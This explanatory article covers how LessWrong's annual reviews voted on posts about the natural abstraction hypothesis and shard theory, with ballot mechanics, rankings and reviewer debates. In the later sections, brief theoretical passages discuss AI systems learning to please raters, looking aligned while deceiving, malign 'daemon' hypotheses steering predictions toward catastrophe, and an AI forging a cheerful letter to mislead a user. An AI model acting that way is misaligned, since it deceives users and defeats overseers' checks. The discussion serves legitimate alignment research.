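# How LessWrong's annual reviews judged the posts on natural abstraction and shard theory

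## What is the LessWrong Annual Review, and what do the two ideas claim?

LessWrong is an online forum devoted to improving human reasoning and decision-making. Its users post essays on rationality, science and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Many of the AI posts concern alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people want. Every December, in the Annual Review, users nominate posts at least a year old that still seem worthwhile, write assessments of them and vote. In their overview of the process, the site's staff compare it to peer review.

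The main posts setting out two ideas about alignment have gone through the LessWrong Annual Review. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, put forward the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is the claim that the world has natural summaries, that most human concepts are among them, and that very different minds, including AI systems, will arrive at them. Shard theory, from Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, is about where values come from. In this theory, a person's values, and perhaps those of a trained AI, are a collection of separate influences on decisions. Past rewards built up each influence, and certain situations activate it.

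### Why go back to old posts?

Readers can vote any post up or down from the day it appears, and the running total is its karma. Oliver Habryka (2020), in *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, called such votes useful for allocating attention but "ephemeral and frequently news-driven". Karma also doesn't separate posts that score highly because everyone agrees they are true and important from those that score highly because they offer an exciting hypothesis, which matters a good deal for speculative work. Habryka thought a year was probably long enough for the excitement to wear off and short enough for people to remember how an idea had affected their thinking.

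RobertM, another member of the LessWrong team, gave a harsher reason in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025). Mathematicians can check proofs and physicists can often repeat experiments, but neither method works for most of what LessWrong's writers argue about. Even when someone can run a quick machine-learning experiment, it is often unclear how much the result bears on the original question. This description fits both natural abstraction and shard theory fairly well.

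The Review also rewards authors. The team printed the results for posts from 2018, 2019 and 2020 as books, then stopped because each set took four or five months of staff time. The top fifty posts now get a prominent place on the site instead.

### The stages of the 2022 Review

The Review of posts from 2022 ran from December 2023 to the end of January 2024, in three stages that Habryka set out in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023). It opened with two weeks of preliminary voting, in which a post needed two votes to advance. During the next four weeks, users discussed the nominated posts and wrote reviews, which are comments assessing a post. Habryka suggested that reviewers address what the post adds, how it changed their thinking or actions, whether its claims are accurate, and whether anyone could test part of it. The team also encouraged authors to review their own posts. The last stage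 was the final vote, open only to posts with at least one written review. The voting page showed those reviews beside each post so that voters would at least skim them.

About 3 percent of the posts published in 2022 reached the final ballot of that year's review. Ben Pace (2024), in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, counted 5,330 posts, of which 579 appeared in the nominations, 363 reached the discussion phase and 168 made the final ballot. So even a low-ranked post on the final ballot was one that at least two people remembered and at least one person wrote about.

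A commenter on the 2025 announcement pointed out an awkward side effect of the rule. A critic who writes the first review of a post puts that post on the ballot. If the critic thinks the post doesn't belong there, it is better to keep quiet or wait until someone who likes the post reviews it first.

### What 500 points buy

In the final vote, each user had 500 points to allocate. A vote of +1 meant "good", +4 "important" and +9 "extremely important", and negative votes followed the same scale down to −9. According to Raemon (2022), in *2020 Review*, a vote of strength *n* used (*n*² + *n*)/2 points, so the first unit of strength used one point, the second used two, and the ninth used nine.

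| Vote | Label | Cost | Number of such votes for 500 points | Total score they add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | good | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| +4 | important | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| +9 | extremely important | 45 | 11, with 5 points left | 99 |

Nobody could use the first row in full, since the 2022 ballot held only 168 posts. A more realistic ballot might have five votes of +9, twenty of +4 and seventy-five of +1, which uses exactly 500 points. Users could also exceed 500 points, in which case the system shrank all their votes. Someone who gave twenty posts a +9 would use 900 points. The system would divide the 45 points for each vote by 1.8, giving 25, and use the formula to convert that back to a vote of about 6.6 per post.

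Weak votes use few points under this scheme, which allows some tactical voting. A commenter on the 2020 vote noticed that giving −1 to nearly all of that year's 122 posts would use about 122 points and leave three quarters of a voter's points for their favourites. Another commenter, under Habryka's *Vote in the LessWrong review* (2024), worried that people who come to the site only for AI, or only for everything else, could vote down all the posts in the other half. If many voters did this in 2022, it had little visible effect on the totals, since 161 of the 168 posts finished above zero.

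The rules on who could vote, and how much each vote counted, changed over the years. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote on the posts of 2018. For the posts of 2019, the team let everyone who had registered before that year vote, and kept a separate tally for high-karma users. Later reviews had similar cut-offs. According to its announcement, voting in the 2022 Review required an account from before January 2022, although the later voting page gave 2021, probably by mistake. Newer users could still write reviews. According to Raemon's *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024), votes from users with 1,000 karma had counted three times as much as other votes in the preceding few years, an arbitrary threshold that Raemon planned to replace with a sliding scale. By the Review of 2024 posts, in which 363 people voted, the team was multiplying each vote by the user's "Strong Vote power", the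 weight of that user's strongest ordinary karma vote (*Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 2026). Raw scores from different years are therefore hard to compare.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A tree is made of a huge number of moving molecules, but almost none of that detail matters to someone across the field. Whether the tree will shade the bench this afternoon or fall on the house in the next storm depends on a few facts, such as where it stands, how tall it is and whether it is rotten. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) built a research programme on the idea that most of the world is like this, and split the idea into three claims.

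Wentworth called the first claim abstractability. For most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Write *X* for the complete microscopic state of the tree, *Y* for the state of something distant, and *f*(*X*) for the short summary. The claim is then roughly that

P(*Y* | *X*) ≈ P(*Y* | *f*(*X*)),

so that once you know the summary, the remaining detail about the tree tells you next to nothing more about *Y*. The reason Wentworth gave is that noise and chaos destroy detail on the way. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their starting positions soon grows until it swamps everything except the quantities that never change: the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. These are the quantities a physicist uses to describe a gas.

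The second claim, human-compatibility, is that such summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. The word "tree" would then refer to information that is useful at a distance because of how the world is structured, and its meaning would depend little on the quirks of English or human eyesight. The third claim, convergence, extends this to other minds, so a child, an alien and a neural network trained on video would all come to use approximately the same concept of a tree.

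Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The world might abstract well while people divide it into idiosyncratic concepts, or people might use the natural summaries while AI systems find others that predict just as well. Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical, a matter of proving theorems about which systems learn which concepts. The tools for testing the claims did not yet exist in 2021, and Wentworth planned to spend at least six months building them with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk. Wentworth and David Lorell later recast natural abstractions as "natural latents", hidden variables that satisfy two mathematical conditions.

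The natural abstraction hypothesis matters for alignment because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone has preferences about the quantum state of the universe. To act on human values, an AI has to identify what those values refer to, which are parts of a model inside a human head. Wentworth called this the pointers problem. If the hypothesis is true, the AI's own model of the world will already contain something close to the human concepts, and engineers could specify precisely which ones they mean. If it is false, the AI's model may have no clear equivalent of "person" or "harm".

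### Shard theory

Shard theory starts from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a numerical signal called reward changes how likely a system is to act in certain ways. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) explains the theory using the example of a baby and a lollipop.

The baby moves more or less at random, and one day gets a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar activates innate reward circuitry. This circuitry is crude and can't recognize a lollipop, but it strengthens whatever the brain was computing shortly before the sugar arrived, including something like "red disk in view, so reach for it". That computation is then more likely to run the next time the baby sees a red disk, and it grows stronger if it leads to sugar again. If crying brought the lollipop within reach, the circuitry strengthens the computation behind the crying too, and the two computations become linked. After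 enough repetitions, the child has a lollipop shard, a learned influence on its decisions that is active mainly when lollipops are around.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, published a summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, that explains friendship the same way. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. In time, the friend's presence alone makes the person want to spend time together.

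In this story, the child ends up wanting lollipops and company, not the firing of its own reward circuitry, even though that firing alone shaped its desires. The overview uses heroin as an example. Most people know that the drug would activate their reward circuitry more than almost anything else, but they avoid it because a heroin shard would push aside everything else they value. The theory treats such decisions as a kind of bargaining among shards, in which existing shards block an experience that would strengthen a rival. It also allows for less coherent people, such as a drinker who carefully avoids bars but binges once inside one.

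If AI systems acquire values this way, alignment could be partial. Training might produce a system in which some of its many shards care about human interests, and on the overview's account those shards would keep bargaining for human interests as the system became more capable. Researchers could also study people and today's AI systems to learn, with steadily better results, which patterns of reward produce which values. The overview says the attempt will probably fail. It also acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain how adults get better at learning from mistakes, sometimes years afterwards and without new punishment, since a crude reward circuit should not make that possible.

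Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, and Pope wrote up the theory with Charles Foster and Logan Smith in *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence of twelve posts. The overview came from SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, where a group named Team Shard worked under Wentworth. So the two ideas did not come from rival camps, and they fit together to some degree, since a shard can respond only to concepts that the network already represents, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts those will be.

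### The posts

Wentworth wrote all of the main posts on natural abstraction:

- "Alignment By Default" (August 2020) argues that if human values are a natural abstraction, an AI might learn them without much special effort from its designers.
- "The Pointers Problem" (November 2020) sets out the difficulty that human values refer to things in a human's model of the world.
- "Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro" (April 2021) states the three claims and a plan for testing them.
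- "The Telephone Theorem" (August 2021) is a mathematical result about which information survives over long distances.
- "Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update" (September 2021) reports on the first months of the project.
- "How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search" (August 2022) proposes finding the part of a trained AI that searches for plans and aiming it at a goal people choose.

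On the shard theory side, Turner was an author of every one:

- "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome" (July 2022) argues that genes cannot directly write learned concepts into the brain, so that values must largely come from learning.
- "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" (July 2022, with Pope) urges researchers to study how people come to have values.
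- "Reward is not the optimization target" (July 2022) denies that reinforcement learning by default produces systems that seek reward for its own sake.
- "The shard theory of human values" (September 2022, with Pope) is the central statement of the theory.
- "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" (December 2022) attacks the usual division of alignment into choosing a training objective that captures what we want and getting the trained system to pursue it.

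The vote that ended in early 2022 covered the two posts from 2020, and the vote a year later covered those from 2021. The six posts from 2022 were in the vote whose results Pace published in February 2024, and five of them finished in the top fifty.

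## Where did the posts place in the votes, and did karma predict it?

Four of the five main shard theory posts finished in the top fifty of their year. The natural abstraction posts placed less consistently. The two from 2020 made the top fifty, the three from 2021 all finished in the lower half, and the one from 2022 came 40th. Karma predicted the placement of the best-known posts on the 2022 ballot fairly well, but it was a poor predictor for several of the posts on these two ideas.

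Raemon published the results in *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023) and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), and Pace published those for 2022. The table includes some related posts. "The Plan" and "Selection Theorems" set out Wentworth's wider research programme, which includes natural abstraction, and "Contra shard theory" critiques shard theory. The last three posts in the table date from 2023.

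| Posts from | Voters | Post | Subject | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | "Alignment By Default" | natural abstraction | top 50 of 122 |
| 2020 | 211 | "The Pointers Problem" | natural abstraction | top 50 of 122 |
| 2021 | 238 | "The Plan" | Wentworth's wider programme | 22nd of 149 |
| 2021 | 238 | "Selection Theorems" | Wentworth's wider programme | 25th of 149 |
| 2021 | 238 | "Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro" | natural abstraction | 90th of 149 |
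| 2021 | 238 | "The Telephone Theorem" | natural abstraction | 105th of 149 |
| 2021 | 238 | "Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update" | natural abstraction | 120th of 149 |
| 2022 | 333 | "Reward is not the optimization target" | shard theory | 5th of 168 |
| 2022 | 333 | "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" | shard theory | 13th of 168 |
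| 2022 | 333 | "Just Retarget The Search" | natural abstraction | 40th of 168 |
| 2022 | 333 | "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" | shard theory | 44th of 168 |
| 2022 | 333 | "The shard theory of human values" | shard theory | 49th of 168 |
| 2022 | 333 | "Contra shard theory" | critique of shard theory | 117th of 168 |
| 2022 | 333 | "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome" | shard theory | 146th of 168 |
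| 2023 | 408 | "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques" | natural abstraction | 14th of 214 |
| 2023 | 408 | "Natural Latents: The Math" | natural abstraction | 17th of 214 |
| 2023 | 408 | "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" | Pope on AI risk | 87th of 214 |

### Natural abstraction: a dip in 2021

After the 2020 vote, users could donate to a prize pool in support of particular posts. "Alignment By Default" received at least one donation, from a donor who cited its "surprisingly convincing argument" for something the donor had thought too unlikely to be worth considering. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, matched these donations and gave another $10,000 for prizes that depended mainly on the vote.

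A year later, the posts that reported on the research itself did much worse. The same voters placed Wentworth's "The Plan" and "Selection Theorems" 22nd and 25th, so a general dislike of him or the programme can't explain the low places of the other three. The likelier reason is that those three had a narrower use. Project announcements and progress reports lose much of their value once the project has moved on, and "The Telephone Theorem" is mathematics that many voters would have had trouble judging.

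However, "Natural Latents: The Math" came 17th in the vote on 2023 posts despite its mathematics. It was the main contribution that year from Wentworth, who originated the idea of natural abstraction. By then he and Lorell had a more finished result. "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques", an outside summary and critique of Wentworth's work, placed slightly higher, at 14th. The *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* lists the user LawrenceC as its poster.

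Neither idea has a post of its own in the top fifty for 2024. The fifty include a post by Wentworth, but according to LessWrong's summary, it argues that alignment researchers have drifted towards easy problems and away from the ones that matter. LessWrong's list of past Reviews shows that every Review since 2020 has opened between 1 and 5 December and ended with results in the first week of February, so the results for posts from 2025 are due in February 2027.

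### Shard theory: the critiques beat the theory

The two shard theory posts that did best, "Reward is not the optimization target" and "Inner and outer alignment", argue against ideas that other alignment researchers were using. A reader can accept either argument without believing that human values are made of shards. The post that states the theory came 49th, just inside the top fifty.

"Reward is not the optimization target" was fifth in the preliminary voting, according to RobertM's follow-up to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, and was still fifth after several weeks of reviews and discussion. "Simulators", an influential essay on how to think about language models, fell from third to 15th over the same period.

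"Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome" did worst, at 146th, but its total was still above zero. The critique, "Contra shard theory", came 117th. Voters were judging how valuable each post was and could have given both a high score or neither, so these two places don't show who was right.

No post in the 2023 results has shard theory in its title, although Turner and Pope both had posts on the ballot. Turner's best result was 18th, for "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector", an experiment in changing what a language model writes by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity as it runs. Turner's "Think carefully before calling RL policies 'agents'", a warning about terminology in reinforcement learning, came 153rd. Pope's two posts, both about how dangerous AI is likely to be, came 87th and 127th.

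Prize money became less closely tied to the votes over time. For the 2020 posts, the team gave authors prizes of $1,000 or $500. For 2022, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* announced cash only for reviewers, and 31 of the 227 reviews earned between $50 and $200. The top fifty posts got specially designed pages with artwork.

### How well did karma predict the places?

LessWrong's team has a stake in whether karma predicts the vote, since a vote that only reproduced the karma ranking would hardly be worth two months of work. After the second Review, Habryka wrote in *2019 Review* (2021) that the results had shown "little correlation" with karma in both years. Habryka called this an important sanity check and trusted the vote much more than a list of posts sorted by karma.

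Habryka gave no figure, and the remark covers only posts from 2018 and 2019, which predate all the posts on natural abstraction and shard theory. Only 59 people voted on the 2018 posts and 88 on the 2019 posts.

The 2022 results look different. Of the posts with a positive total that year, 37 were also among the hundred or so 2022 posts with the most links from elsewhere on the site. For these 37, the rank correlation between final place and karma in December 2023, around when the Review opened, was about 0.7, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. So karma predicted the vote fairly well for well-known posts, most of them about AI. The correlation could easily be weaker on the rest of the ballot, which mixed posts on first aid and relationships with posts on neural networks.

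Among the six main posts from 2022, karma got the top and the bottom right and the middle wrong:

| Post | Karma, December 2023 | Links from elsewhere on the site | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reward is not the optimization target" | 341 | 63 | 5th |
| "The shard theory of human values" | 238 | 43 | 49th |
| "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" | 186 | 20 | 44th |
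| "Just Retarget The Search" | 167 | 46 | 40th |
| "Inner and outer alignment" | 115 | 18 | 13th |
| "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome" | 90 | 15 | 146th |

The middle four finished in the reverse order of their karma, but three of them were within ten places of one another, which is too close to mean much. By contrast, "Inner and outer alignment" ranked 35th by karma and ninth in the vote among the 37 well-linked posts, the largest shift of any post in the group.

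"The shard theory of human values" had more than twice as much karma as "Inner and outer alignment" and finished 36 places below it. Readers may upvote an exciting hypothesis when it appears, and voters may be less generous a year later if it is still a hypothesis. "Inner and outer alignment" makes a narrower argument, which people could go on using. The votes alone can't establish this explanation, because they don't include reasons.

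Ranked by links, "The shard theory of human values" was joint tenth among all the posts of 2022, and "Inner and outer alignment" was joint 48th. People writing about alignment evidently kept referring to the central shard theory post, though voters didn't rank it very highly. Some of those links came from critics, and a post can rank highly by links because it is worth arguing with, even if it is wrong.

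The shard theory post later rose 28 points to about 266 karma, and "Inner and outer alignment" rose 35 points to about 150. Part of the increase may be due to the Review, which put both posts in front of new readers, so the December 2023 figures are a fairer test of whether karma predicted the vote.

Karma did not separate three posts in the 2021 results. All three had 167 or 168 karma, but "Worst-case thinking in AI alignment" came 48th, "You are probably underestimating how good self-love can be" came 50th, and Wentworth's "Project Intro" came 90th. The first two both give advice that a reader could still apply a year later, though they have little else in common. "Project Intro" mostly described work that Wentworth was about to do.

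### What can a place show?

A high ranking is fairly good evidence that a number of committed users still valued a post after a year or more, but a low ranking is much harder to interpret, mainly because most voters don't vote on most posts.

In the 2022 Review, 333 people cast 5,007 votes on 168 posts. That is an average of about 30 votes per post, compared with about 19 in the 2021 Review. Each voter cast about 15 votes on average, but the typical voter cast fewer, because a few people rate a great many posts. In the 2023 Review, the site asked everyone to cast at least six votes, but only 161 of the 408 voters did, so more than half rated five or fewer of the more than two hundred posts.

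The final order depends on the sum of the votes, so a post that few people voted on can place the same as one that divided voters. A post that gets +4 from ten people and no other votes totals 40, and so does a post that gets +4 from thirty people and −4 from twenty. A post's place doesn't show this difference, but the published results also show the individual votes as coloured dots, green for positive and red for negative. For a technical post such as "The Telephone Theorem", a small readership is at least as plausible an explanation for its place as disapproval.

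Small differences in place mean even less. Someone on the team plotted the scores that users with at least 1,000 karma had given the posts of 2020, and saw gaps after the 4th, 8th and 14th posts and "maybe" one more drop at number 53. If the scores for 2022 had a similar shape, the post in fifth place scored clearly higher than the one in 49th, but 40th and 49th were close to a tie.

Many posts never got a place, including 195 that dropped out of the 2022 Review after the discussion phase because nobody had reviewed them. Posts with high karma had dropped out the same way in earlier years. LessWrong's archive for 2020 lists "Alignment By Default" with 174 karma and two reviews, while "Thiel on Progress and Stagnation", with 173 karma, stayed off the ballot because it had none. Turner's shard theory post "A shot at the diamond-alignment problem" is missing from the published 2022 results,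 but they include "Contra shard theory", which discusses the same thought experiment about training an AI to want diamonds.

A post's supporters also don't always review it. After the 2019 vote, a commenter was surprised that "Thoughts on Human Models", which they considered one of the five or so most important posts on AI safety of the previous five years, had placed low. They hadn't reviewed it, partly out of modesty, because they worked with one of its authors and were not an alignment researcher. Another reason was that nobody could see the running totals, which made it hard to know which posts needed help.

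The voters were not a random sample of readers, and some people's votes counted for more than others'. In the 2022 Review, the 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma cast 56 percent of the votes. The team tripled the weight of those votes, which gave the group roughly 79 percent of the total influence, assuming that its votes were about as strong as everyone else's before the tripling. The 24 voters with at least 10,000 karma had about 23 percent of the total influence. The 2023 Review replaced the tripling with a sliding scale, which gives most long-term users eight or nine times the weight of a basic vote and a few as much as fourteen times.

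This weighting can change the winner. Among all voters in the 2020 Review, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid came first by a wide margin, while users with at least 1,000 karma preferred a draft report on when advanced AI might arrive. But the team found little difference in which posts made the top ten. One commenter thought high-karma users would naturally be keener on technical alignment posts than the wider community. If so, the weighting should have helped Wentworth's 2021 posts, but they still finished in the lower half.

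Voters could also usually see who had written each post. The first Review hid authors' names and shuffled the posts, but the team later moved away from this, as Raemon noted in a comment on *The 2023 LessWrong Review*. Wentworth and Turner were both well known on the site by 2022, and some voters may have favoured their posts because they recognised the names. That can't explain much of the difference in placement among each author's own posts, though, since Turner's posts from that year ranged from 5th to 146th.

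## What did reviewers make of "Alignment By Default" and the pointers problem?

Wentworth's two main posts from 2020 each received two written reviews, one by Wentworth and one by someone else. The reviewers largely accepted that different learning systems will form similar concepts of ordinary things such as trees. They were less convinced by the more hopeful parts of "Alignment By Default", and one of them doubted that "human values" is this kind of concept. The outside reviewer of the pointers problem post thought the problem was important but already known.

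### How an AI could become aligned by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks what happens if AI research continues as before, with more data, more computing power and plenty of trial and error, and nobody finds a special technique for alignment. He gives this about a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned AI.

The argument starts from the idea that a simulation can contain information without its users knowing where to find it. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but nothing in it is labelled "tree", so anyone who wanted to count them would have to work out which arrangements of molecules qualify. Similarly, a perfect simulation of some people would contain their values, but engineers couldn't give those values to an AI as its goal without knowing where in the simulation to find them.

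Neural networks seem to do better. Some networks trained only to predict unlabelled data (unsupervised learning) end up with a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth notes that this happens with a fair variety of designs and datasets. He attributes it to limited capacity, since a network can't track every molecule and has to predict from compact summaries such as "tree".

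Wentworth thought such a network would probably also learn a simple representation of human values. He put the chance at 70 percent for a broad class of systems trained to predict. He expected values to be a separable part of the information in the natural concept of a human, roughly as branching patterns are in the concept of a tree. The obvious objection is that our values are a jumble of heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replied that a tree is a biological jumble too, and the concept of a tree still works. His largest source of doubt was whether the argument extends from things to their properties.

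Engineers next train the system on data about what people want, but such data are only a proxy. If people rate an assistant's answers, for example, their ratings measure what pleased someone who read each answer for thirty seconds, which is not quite the same as what was good for the user. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would therefore learn to please raters.

Wentworth hoped that poor data might help here. If the ratings are noisy enough, they fit "do what is good for the user" about as well as "do what this rater will approve", and the first is easier to learn because the network already represents it. As an invented example, suppose it takes 10 bits of information to pick out the existing concept of human values and 200 bits to build a detailed model of the raters, which predicts each rating better by a hundredth of a bit on average. The rater model's better predictions make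 up for its extra 190 bits after 19,000 ratings. Below that number, a system that favours the shortest overall explanation of the data will use the concept of human values, and above it the system will switch to modelling the raters. Noisier ratings reduce the rater model's advantage and postpone the switch. But the ratings also have to be good enough to single out human values, and Wentworth admitted that there might be no level of quality that satisfies both conditions.

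He expected most training objectives to fail this test. Developers would have to try many of them and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which would favour systems that look aligned without detecting deception. He gave this stage a 10 to 20 percent chance of success if the first stage had worked. Multiplying that by his estimate for the first stage gives 7 to 14 percent, hence his overall figure of "about 10". He then halved the figure for the long term, because the aligned AI would have to help align its successors and nobody could be sure that it was aligned itself.

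Researchers might avoid the second stage by finding the representation of values inside the network and using it directly. Wentworth wasn't confident that they would recognise it, since nobody knows what kind of mathematical object human values are.

Wentworth gave this path low odds but thought it might have a better chance than some deliberate alignment schemes, because when it works, the AI pursues actual human values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. It usually represents those goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, but people may not have such a function. HCH, another proposal, imitates a person with an enormous hierarchy of assistants, and it can't be better aligned than that bureaucracy would be. The difference between actual human values and these approximations could matter a great deal if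 each generation of AI magnifies the errors of the one that designed it.

### Are human values a natural concept?

One reviewer asked whether *Alignment By Default* describes a fairly direct technical path to an aligned superintelligent AI, setting aside what would happen "by default".

The reviewer mostly agreed with the starting point, that human brains and image-recognition networks both seem to have a concept of a tree and neither seems to have a concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part". But the reviewer attributed this to the learner's biases as well as to the world. Brains are built to look for patterns that recur, occupy a limited region of space and time, and consist of smaller patterns close together. Image networks share these biases to a lesser extent, and the reviewer expected future systems to share them more because they are so useful.

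This is a friendly amendment, but it weakens the claim that very different minds will converge on the same concepts. If concepts depend partly on the learner's biases, a system with unusual biases could form different ones and still predict well. Whether the hypothesis holds for a particular AI then depends on how people built it.

The reviewer also thought naturalness was a matter of degree. People can form the head-or-thumb concept, but it would be among the last ideas to come to mind when they look at something. More prominent concepts take few examples to convey. If a stranger who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets, you will assume they mean power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from. Wentworth's second stage relies on the same effect for human values.

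The reviewer then split "human values" into two meanings. One is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after the Long Reflection, a hypothetical period in which humanity takes as long as it needs to work out what is good. The reviewer wouldn't recognise that concept even after seeing ten examples, so it can hardly be prominent. The other is whatever people mean by the phrase. An AI could learn this from ordinary text, with no need for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Researchers could then try to locate the concept by saying "human values" to the AI and seeing which neurons respond. The reviewer thought this probably wouldn't work, and that labelled examples probably wouldn't either. Even if one of them did, the everyday concept is contradictory. The reviewer thought an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the words would put on displays of virtue and group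 loyalty and do little to improve the world.

Wentworth conceded much of this. He was fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other humans. He was much less confident that the values themselves are, for the reasons the reviewer gave. Replying to the other review, he added that values vary across cultures far more than the category "tree" does, and that almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between values and their inputs.

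Readers could easily miss the distinction between values and their inputs, because "Alignment By Default" never makes it. Wentworth's 70 percent estimate in that post was for a simple representation of human values. He introduced the distinction in "The Pointers Problem", published three months later, and didn't say in these replies whether the estimate should change. A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which values don't need to be a natural concept as long as they are simple to describe in terms of natural concepts. In his reply to the other review, Wentworth wrote that whatever humans have in place of a utility function needs to add little complexity to a system that has already learned many natural abstractions.

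The reviewer saw a "big kernel of truth" in the idea that future AI systems will probably have motivations that involve abstract concepts, and that designers should take advantage of helpful ones such as "I am following human norms" or "I am trying to do what my programmer wants". But they thought 10 percent was much too high, because people would still have to choose the right concepts, connect them to the AI's motivation, notice when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations, and test the system in a sealed environment. If things did turn out well along these lines, the reviewer expected it to be because people had solved those problems by trial and error while AI was improving slowly. In that case, the path should not be called "by default", and researchers might as well start on the problems now.

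### Fewer labels, but the old dangers

The other reviewer also cared little about whether alignment would happen by default and was more interested in using the path as a deliberate technique. They restated its central idea without mentioning neural networks.

An AI might receive a constant stream of observations but only an occasional label saying whether something is good. If the rule behind the labels is complicated, learning it from labels alone takes a huge number of them. But the rule may be short to state once the AI understands the process that produces its observations. In that case, the AI can learn most of what it needs from the observations and requires few labels. The reviewer was confident that someone could make this argument rigorous.

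A standard result in learning theory gives an idea of the possible saving. Suppose the true rule takes *K* bits to describe and every label is correct. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with *n* labelled examples will then, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on at most a fraction

ε = (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

of new examples from the same source. For an error rate of 1 percent with 99 percent confidence, a rule of 10,000 bits needs about 690,000 labels. If understanding the world cuts the description to 100 bits, about 7,400 are enough.

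This version also still works under Wentworth's correction about inputs. The reviewer had at first taken him to mean that values themselves are natural abstractions, and added a note admitting the mistake but maintaining that the analysis still applied. The saving requires only that values be easier to express through learned concepts than through raw data, which is true in either case.

However, the AI still needs some labels and an assumption about how they relate to human values, and the reviewer pointed out that this assumption can fail in all the usual ways. The formula has a similar limit. It covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't help if a rule works throughout training and then fails disastrously in a new situation.

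The reviewer worried most that this kind of failure could be deliberate. A system that tries to explain its observations considers many hypotheses, and some contain agents with their own aims, which the reviewer called daemons. One such hypothesis is that the AI's world is a simulation run by beings who want to influence whoever relies on the AI's predictions. This hypothesis can predict as well as the true one until a wrong prediction would benefit those beings. The reviewer thought unsupervised learning offers little protection against this.

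Wentworth partly agreed that the post had neglected the problem, but thought there were good arguments that it wasn't serious. He soon gave one in a review of another post, "The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign". He argued that an agent inside a hypothesis has a limited amount of influence, and permanently loses some whenever the hypothesis predicts worse than its rivals. It can gain more only if something in the outside world lets it benefit from predicting accurately. Otherwise, its influence falls to zero in the long run.

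The reviewer wasn't reassured by this, because even limited influence may be enough for one catastrophic move, such as getting the AI to rewrite itself as something openly hostile. The reviewer thought some alignment schemes could defend against this by having the AI ask its user whenever its leading hypotheses seriously disagree. Value learning is harder to protect, because predicting everything observable doesn't determine what the user wants. A hostile hypothesis could model the user's whole life as a performance, like *The Truman Show* with the user in on the act, and assign them completely alien values that fit all the same behaviour. Wentworth's argument that bad hypotheses lose influence doesn't obviously cover this case, since it depends on those hypotheses making worse predictions.

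They also argued about whether the comparison with IRL and HCH was fair. The reviewer suspected Wentworth of looking harder for flaws in other people's approaches than in his own. The reviewer argued that IRL could also learn the true values if researchers knew what kind of object human values are, and that Wentworth's approach would suffer from the same ignorance if they didn't. HCH might fail because groups of people can do things that none of their members want, but the patterns behind such failures might also be natural abstractions, and an AI could latch onto those. Wentworth replied that he had been comparing best cases, and that he meant only the kinds of IRL that try to learn a utility function, which narrows the claim considerably.

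Overall, the reviewer judged the post "quite insightful and important, if somewhat too optimistic". Neither reviewer calculated an alternative to the 10 percent, and Wentworth's own figures for the two stages were rough judgements. The criticism of what each stage assumes is more useful.

### What the pointers problem is

Wentworth's distinction between values and their inputs comes from *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which is about how an AI could learn human values when the things people value are parts of their own picture of the world. Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, the statistical term for quantities that people infer but never observe directly. We sense light and sound, but we care about people and trees, including their actual state even when we will never learn it.

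Suppose Anna wants her grandmother, who lives abroad, to be well. She thinks, correctly, that the chance of this is 60 percent. When her grandmother is well, 90 percent of her letters are cheerful, and when she is unwell, 15 percent are. By Bayes' theorem, a cheerful letter raises Anna's estimate to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.9,

and a gloomy one lowers it to 0.15. An AI now offers to help, without telling Anna how. It could hire a nurse, which would raise the true chance to 80 percent, or it could forge a cheerful letter.

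| Plan | Chance that the grandmother is well | Anna's average estimate after the next letter |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Hire a nurse | 80% | 71% |
| Forge a cheerful letter | 60% | 90% |

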